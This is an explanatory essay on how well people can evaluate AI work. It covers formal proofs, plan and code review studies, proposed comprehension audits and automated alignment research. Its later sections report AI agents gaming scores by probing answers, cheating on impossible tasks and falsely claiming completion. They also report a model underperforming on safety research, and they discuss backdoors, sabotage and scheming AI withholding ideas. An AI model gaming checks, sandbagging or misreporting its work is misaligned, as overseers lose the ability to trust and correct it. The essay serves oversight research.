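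Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already warned about this gap in a declaration published on 11 September on the blog of one of them, Terence Tao (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but argued that mathematicians want understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. When people solve a famous problem, they usually have to invent a new idea or method. Others then simplify it, and it may eventually appear in textbooks. A company that uses famous problems as a benchmark can collect the solutions without going through this process.

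Lean can make it easier to skip explaining a proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that the classification of finite simple groups was too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully, and that understanding an AI's work may also take "a village of mathematicians". Formalisation can also help people understand a proof. In 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for help checking a proof he still had small doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it in Lean without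 fully understanding it, and Scholze said Lean had helped them navigate "the thick jungle that this proof is".

One result shows how much people can gain just from learning what is true. Matrices are grids of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of the grids makes the work 2³ = 8 times larger, so the exponent is 3. Faster methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected that it could reach 2, which would make the work only 4 times larger. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a 111-page paper on 24 November giving the exponent as 9/4, together with a partial machine-checked proof. At that exponent, doubling the width makes the work about 4.8 times larger, and no method could do essentially better for very large grids.

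Someone who trusts this result can use it without following any of the proof. For example, she can stop looking for a method with an exponent of 2.1. But she doesn't know why the limit is 9/4, so she can't tell whether a similar limit applies to a related problem, or whether she could avoid it by accepting approximate answers. To find out, she has to understand the proof or ask the AI again. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 October results, they would find many further uses for them, some practical.

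An evaluator can accept or reject a proof without this understanding, but she needs it to judge whether the theorem applies to a particular case, as she usually must when evaluating a plan.

### A compression program with a proof

Programmers can state and prove theorems about software in the same way. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI used Lean to rewrite zlib, a widely used library for compressing files. The new version passed the original library's tests. The AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns the same data, at every compression level. Testing could not establish this, because there are far too many possible files.

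The statement takes one sentence to explain, and a programmer can judge it without reading the rest of the code. But the theorem doesn't require the program to make files smaller or run quickly. A program that "compressed" a file by copying it unchanged would satisfy the theorem, because copying it back would return the original. The tests help with some of these gaps, but someone has to notice the gaps first. A program that has been proved correct can also fail if the software underneath it is faulty. In April 2026, programmers on Hacker News (2026) discussed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs finished Lean programs. The error was not in the kernel, so it gave no reason to doubt any theorem.

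Sometimes people can write a specification that leaves out much less. De Moura wrote a three-line program that applies a change to every item in a branching data structure, and asked an AI for a more efficient version that provably gives the same results. The AI wrote about 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. De Moura could read his own three lines and be confident of what the longer program computes. This works when a slow, obvious version of a program exists. De Moura says AI will write the proofs and the code and even draft specifications, but that reading a specification and confirming that it is what one meant "remains the human job".

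### What carries over to plans

One reply to Yudkowsky is that people could ask a powerful AI for checkable tools instead of plans. An AI might rewrite the software that hospitals and banks depend on and prove that a stranger on the network can never read a patient's records. People would have to check the statement being proved and its definitions, but they would not have to check the code or trust the AI. They would then benefit greatly from an AI far more capable than they are, so the claim that people can rely only on outputs they can follow is too strong.

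It does not refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim about pivotal acts. A library of proven software would not stop a rival from building a dangerous AI, although it could make breaking into other computers harder for such an AI. The tools also limit only the harms that someone has thought to include in a specification, and specifications don't usually cover persuading an employee to hand over a password.

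Parts of a plan can have specifications too. Suppose an AI proposes how to reroute electricity while engineers repair a substation. The grid's operator could require that no power line carries more than its rated load. Given a description of the grid, the AI might prove that its plan meets this requirement at every level of demand within a specified range. The operator would not need to follow the proof, which would be much stronger evidence than a few simulations.

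But the theorem would have the form "*if* this description of the grid is accurate, no line exceeds its rating". On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed while carrying less than their rated load, because they had sagged into overgrown trees. The failures led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Even a flawless proof about loads would not have revealed this danger unless someone had included trees in the model.

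The operator has to judge whether trees matter from evidence such as inspections and records of past failures, because Lean can't check that. This is still easier than judging the whole plan, since the assumptions are explicit and she can compare many of them with measurements. For a plan that would change the world in unprecedented ways, there would be few records to check its assumptions against.

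An AI trying to get a bad plan accepted could leave something out of the model or choose a definition that is slightly too weak, even though it could not hide a flaw in the proof. The specification should therefore come from someone other than the AI that has to meet it, and be short enough for people to read closely.

The claim "This plan will go well in the world" has no specification. To write one, people would have to define every outcome they care about, which Wentworth could not do even for a refrigerator. They could substitute precise conditions, such as a limit on deaths and a target for income. But an AI that searches many plans for one that provably meets those conditions may find one that meets them in a way nobody wanted, and its proof would still be valid. A certificate from Lean could then give false confidence to an evaluator who doesn't notice how little of the plan it covers,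 much as online research did to the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments.

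## Reviewing the plans and code of AI agents at work

Most of the work companies give AI agents comes without a formal proof that it is correct. Someone reads the agent's plan, perhaps checks a few of its actions, and then accepts or rejects the result. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't measure how often users judge plans correctly. To measure that, researchers need an experiment in which they know which plans are flawed.

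### Approving a plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant, which ran on the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment, in a simulated environment. Three of the plans were flawed. Depending on their group, people could edit the plans, approve or correct each action, do both, or only watch. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

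These are the results for the 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, nobody checking actions | Correct result, user checking each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 42% |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 95% | 95% | 89% |
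| Book flights | Sound | 86% | 98% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% |

On average, these people trusted both the flawed plans and the sound plans 87% of the time, so their trust did not distinguish between the two. Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable, since it usually worked despite its flaw. But the currency plan could not work, because it put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions.

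The people who could edit plans had a tutorial on this rule and on how to split a step, but only 10–13% of them got a correct result on the currency task. They also damaged sound plans. On the alarm task, 92% of results were correct among people who couldn't edit the plan, compared with under 80% among people who could. One participant found the planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Gaole He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the plans because they were laid out clearly and logically.

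Current agents make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the success rates are out of date. But better agents don't make people better at telling flawed plans from sound ones, and rarer flaws may be even easier to overlook. The participants were paid volunteers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan. Programmers reviewing a plan for their own software may well do better, because they know more about the subject and have more to lose.

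### Errors that appear after approval

The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant usually got the trip wrong. One step was to choose from several suggested itineraries, and the assistant tended to pick one that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan, because the assistant had not yet made the choice.

Across the experiment, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan still failed. In nearly half of the failures, the assistant took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the others, it produced no action that the software could carry out.

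Many different actions can fit the same step of a plan. If a coding agent proposes to "delete the temporary files", the user approves a sensible aim, but the command the agent later writes might delete a folder that also contains customer records. Small risks like this also add up over a long plan. Yet experienced developers tend to treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight.

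Users could check every action instead. But when people couldn't edit the plan, this helped only on the trip task, and most of their trips were still wrong. Real agents also take many more actions than the simulated assistant did. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Software can do some of this work by enforcing limits, such as blocking the agent from deleting anything outside one folder. The user then has to judge one limit instead of hundreds of commands. This protects the customer records, but it doesn't stop the agent from producing a harmless but incorrect itinerary.

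### More code than people can review

Companies can also review the finished code, but agents now write it faster than people can read it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before the changes become part of the product.

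The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The developers' own use of AI tools accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, and the study could not determine how much of the rest came from AI. Longer hours explain little of the gain. The developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

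The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, which the company spread over more code. They still gave AI work some scrutiny, however. AI-written pull requests got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer.

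Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared reviews from early 2024 with reviews from spring 2026 across 224 organisations. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code as before. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. The rate would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on three times as much code.

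Comments per line are only a rough measure of attention. AI-written code may contain more routine lines that need no comment, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person held steady at about 80% when no AI use was detected. It fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% for 42 accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of changes.

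### Whether steady revert rates mean good review

Developers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. At the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise and may have fallen slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to revert more changes if reviewers had begun to let through many more that broke the product.

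But the revert rate depends on the quality of the code as well as the review. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 5, so 5 get through. If better AI tools then reduce the faulty changes to 6, and reviewers catch only 1, 5 still get through. The revert rate stays the same even though reviewers have gone from catching half of the faults to catching a sixth.

Developers also revert only the faults they notice. If a change crashes the website, they may revert it within an hour, but a security hole can stay in the code for years. They don't revert working code for being hard to understand, although it slows later work. A flaw that an AI inserted on purpose would be the least likely to show up in these figures, because the AI would have designed it to go unnoticed.

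Measuring how well people review changes would require something like the bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted to test CriticGPT. A company could add known faults to a sample of changes and count how many its reviewers catch.

The company could also use its reviewers' time more selectively. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. A clinician would review some of the answers, and the rest would go through automatically. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. How much reviewing an agent needs therefore depends on both its accuracy and how well the company can pick out the answers that are likely to be wrong.

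### Inside the AI laboratories

Poor review could do more damage at an AI laboratory than elsewhere, because a fault in its training code can end up in the next model. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of new code at Google and human developers review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest part of the process at Anthropic.

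Each approval can also cover more work than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Anthropic reported that by August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Bodkin and colleagues explain that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. They point out that the definition doesn't require the person to understand the output. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

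Google DeepMind puts more weight on the part people play. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI now does a large part of the work but still depends on people at many points.

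Anthropic's 26% describes research and development work and Google's three-quarters describes new code, so the two figures are hard to compare. Neither measures how well anyone understood the work. A developer who tells an agent to try again after a failed test has corrected its course, even if she doesn't know why the test failed.

People who no longer read the code depend on the agent's account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents' reports can conceal failures. A reviewer who reads only the report might accept work that the agent never finished.

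### Losing the skill to review

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them.

The most direct evidence comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. Developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts and at reading code and finding bugs, which are the skills a reviewer needs. They were also not significantly faster on average.

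Those experiments studied people learning something new, so they don't show that experts forget what they already know. As evidence that they do, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of sustained AI use, research on other kinds of automation, and developers' own accounts. They also review research in which experts depended too heavily on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. The paper argues for a position and contains no new experiment, so it is better evidence that the problem is plausible than of how large it is.

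A reviewer may not need every skill that AI replaces. In data on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that success depended on how well a person understood the problem, not on whether they had trained in coding. People with a moderate grasp of the subject did almost as well as experts. A hospital manager with no coding training might therefore be able to build a scheduling tool with an agent. But the finding is about completing tasks, and it doesn't show whether the manager would notice that the finished tool leaks patients' names.

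Careless approvals could also affect future models, because companies can use people's responses to agents as training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the results of poor oversight. To slow the loss of attention and skill, they recommend interfaces that make users pause at important decisions, regular rotation of reviewers, and practice doing the work without AI.

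### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI laboratories check whether their staff still understand what they approve. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it, so for now the main obstacle to judging the work is the effort it takes.

Their proposed comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

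1. Outside auditors with access to the laboratory's code and records choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some pieces at random and others because they look risky.
2. The auditors study the work before telling the people responsible for it. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
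4. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

No single person has to know everything, but at least one member of the team must be able to answer on each important point. The audit asks whether someone understood the work when the team approved it, so knowledge acquired afterwards doesn't count. It sets three standards:

| Required understanding | What it applies to |
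|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiar | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

After a failure, the laboratory would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the laboratory would have to withdraw affected releases. The auditors would not blame individuals, and the results would not affect anyone's performance review. Expecting an audit might itself help, because in a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more carefully.

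If a share *p* of the laboratory's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to have a 90% chance.

The proposed pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. That seems manageable for a large laboratory. Finding auditors may be harder, because they would need to be as expert as the people they question, and few independent organisations have such staff. Those that do often depend on the laboratories for access or income, which could make them reluctant to report a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give some outside evaluators extensive access, but neither agreement covers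 testing what employees understand.

Another objection is that no team could pass, because nobody fully understands modern AI models. The third standard is meant to answer this by requiring the team to explain only what it built and decided. This also limits what a pass means, since a team could explain its training code perfectly without knowing whether the resulting model is safe.

Competition is a more serious obstacle. A laboratory that pauses work until its staff have caught up loses time to rivals that don't, and it might respond by pressing for easier questions. Bodkin and colleagues think rules that bind every laboratory would be the strongest remedy. Some researchers would instead let AI review AI, without requiring humans to understand the work. Formal proofs already allow people to rely on code they haven't read, but most research decisions have no specification to prove anything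 against. Bodkin and colleagues would keep requiring human understanding until someone makes a strong case that AI review is safe enough.

No laboratory has tried the audits yet. If every team passed a pilot audit, the result would be hard to interpret, because the teams might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy.

Random audits are much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at catching one harmful change. If a laboratory accepts 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and an AI has sabotaged one of them, auditors who choose 22 at random have only a 2.2% chance of picking it. Auditors can improve those odds by looking for suspicious work, but even if they pick the sabotaged piece, the team that approved it may give good answers about everything except the flaw, and the auditors might not know to ask about that.

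## Handing alignment research to AI

Some alignment researchers want AI to do most of the research that a laboratory uses to decide whether its next model is safe, with people judging the results. This proposal depends more directly on human evaluation than any other. But a mistake in this research could do far more damage than most faulty software changes, which a laboratory can recover from.

### Leike's plan

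Leike set out the plan in 2022, while he was at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that people only have to build an AI that can make more progress on the alignment problem than they can, and then use it to help align its successors, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. He calls this a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

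An AI built for alignment research could be safer than a general-purpose assistant, because it would not need internet access, long-term goals or a persistent memory. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either, as long as people threw away any work they could not rigorously check.

The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, the claim Christiano and Wentworth argued about. Part of Leike's evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the share NeurIPS accepts, would agree about 62% of the time. Committees can also agree to accept a paper that turns out to be wrong.

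Leike has a better argument, which is that human research needs evaluation too. If nobody can recognise a good solution to alignment, a person who finds one cannot convince anyone else to use it.

Leike also gives exceptions. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it in the training code. If the code might be malicious, the reviewer can't safely run it to see what happens. He thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

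### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to carry out the plan. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and describes it in AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview. They gave themselves four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. They planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

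The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Since the team was disbanded three years before its deadline, its breakup is poor evidence about whether the plan could work.

Leike went to Anthropic, which now pursues a similar idea. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace.

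### Judging the work or judging its author

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), examines what it would take for people to trust an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He distinguishes evaluating research from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a physicist can judge a string theory textbook by checking its claims, while someone who can't follow the physics can still ask who wrote and reviewed it.

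Most real judgments combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts the suspect could have invented such a good story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

This partly answers Leike's point about human research. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. She may have no such reason to think this of an AI, and would then have to check its work more strictly, even if it were no more skilled than her colleague.

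Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number. Much of ordinary science is harder to judge, but researchers can check it with experiments and mathematical proofs. He calls work *conceptual research* if, when people have to decide whether to rely on it, they can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity, though a great conceptual advance, doesn't count, because physicists could test its predictions.

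He is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can test, and much less so about the conceptual kind.

### Lowering a measured failure rate

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user's mistaken belief, is a problem people can measure. Suppose a model holds to the right answer in 60% of test cases, and in 72% after some new training. It has closed 30% of the gap to a perfect score:

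(0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.3

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and inventing facts. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, training for about 30 minutes per attempt. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

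The agents' score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. On another benchmark, which the team hid from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, but they were far from complete. In two later runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

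The team also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered. But only the agents could learn from their results, and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a more cautious title and calls the human ideas "one-shot".

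In a trial closer to Leike's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The team scored the results with Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic released in 2025, in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge grades the conversation. After about 60 hours, the early version reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

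People did little of the checking of the 1,601 individual methods. They chose the benchmarks, and for each one read about 25 test questions and 25 model answers. Every agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, so that a person could follow what it had tried. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules or didn't match their papers. It later searched the agents' records and found cheating in 2.4% of them, mostly agents rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score. The agents were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared their blind spots.

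The scores also did not rule out side effects. The trained models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by up to 12 percentage points. They still passed the team's check for lost abilities because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

### When the score is wrong

In an April 2026 experiment, AI agents achieved a more impressive score and cheated more inventively. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This imitates people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

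The team scored each method by how much of the accuracy gap between the weak and strong models it closed. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. On a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, two team members spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

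The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and some used the scores to work out the correct ones. An agent would change its answer to a single test question, resubmit everything and see whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right. On programming problems, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

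The team therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of problem. One worked on both mathematics and programming, and the other only on mathematics. When the team tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. That supports Leike's claim for this kind of work. Wen and colleagues also expect that if agents are rewarded only for results, some of their ideas will eventually become hard to check.

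### An argument about systems that do not exist yet

Now suppose an AI writes a paper arguing that MONA, the training method that rewards each step by an overseer's forecast, will remain safe in systems far more capable than people. The argument might go:

1. Training with MONA gives a system no incentive to set up a trick that pays off only at a later step.
2. In experiments, systems trained with MONA did not learn such tricks.
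3. A system will pursue only what its training gave it an incentive to pursue.
4. This will remain true however capable the system becomes.

Farquhar and colleagues have proved a version of the first claim, and a computer could check a formal proof of it. Anyone with the code can rerun the experiments behind the second. Researchers can partly test the third by looking for exceptions in current models. But the conclusion depends on the fourth claim, which nobody can test on systems that don't exist.

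A critic might say that a very capable system could form goals of its own and behave well only while it had to. The paper's author could answer that nothing in training would produce such goals. Both could cite experiments on weaker models, but they would still disagree about how relevant those are. The reviewers would have to decide which argument was better, and they might not find out whether they were right until someone had built the system.

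### Experts who cannot agree

People have been making judgments of this kind about alignment for years without agreeing. Leike himself wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagreed about whether a given piece of conceptual work was real progress. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he and Christiano had been arguing honestly for a decade and "people can't figure out who's right". Yudkowsky doubts that experts who can't settle a dispute between two honest people could verify the work of an AI that might be lying.

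If good work is rare enough, most of the work that even fairly reliable reviewers approve will be bad. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the rest. They approve 9 sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, so an approved proposal has about a 15% chance of being sound. Nobody knows the real proportions, but training an AI on expert approval would tend to make its unsound proposals more convincing.

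Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar case in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), without assuming that the AI is dishonest. They worry about research tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors. On these tasks, AI may make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would look for. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

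People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of sound papers if they overlook an assumption the papers share. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly working against them, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of danger is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions. Like Yudkowsky, Bowkis and colleagues worry that people may discover such a mistake only after releasing a dangerous AI.

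### How people could judge better

Laboratories could spend far more time on each important argument. In the example with 1,000 proposals, an equally accurate and fully independent second review would raise the chance that an approved proposal is sound from 15% to about 77%. If the second group of reviewers makes the same mistakes as the first, the extra review adds almost nothing. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, so some disagreements may fade with more work. But he thinks people have a weak record of settling questions in philosophy and futurism, where they have had much longer to try.

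AI critics and debaters could help reviewers find flaws. But Bowkis and colleagues say that breaking an argument into parts still leaves some that need difficult judgment, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model reveals about a large one. They also say existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

Carlsmith mainly hopes that research people can test will help them judge the research they can't. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate research. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Or they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results.

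The same approach can provide evidence of whether the AI is a reliable researcher. If people can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train an AI on the easiest level and see whether it remains reliable on the next. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on the hardest. But a deceptive AI could behave well on every problem it knew people could check. In 2022 Leike was wary of depending on such evidence even without deception. He compared relying on a model to generalise, without evaluating what it does, to "flying blind".

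Handing over the work in small steps would let people start with the tasks they are best at judging. Carlsmith adds that people could keep supervising an AI even if it is better at research than they are. Each system would have to help evaluate one only slightly more capable than itself, as in the chain of successors described earlier. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this could keep each step manageable, but warn that errors can carry over. For example, if an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, all later research that tries to improve that measure will inherit the flaw.

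### Falling behind on the hardest questions

The successes of 2026 all involved problems whose solutions could be scored. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They add that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than AI's general abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

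Some evidence suggests that AI systems do their least trustworthy work on the hardest tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. These figures don't measure conceptual ability, though. Carlsmith already considered the models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates.

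An AI may also do worse research than it could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI could deliberately withhold its best ideas, and that this could happen even if people judged every paper correctly. They would have no chance to judge the papers the AI chose not to write.
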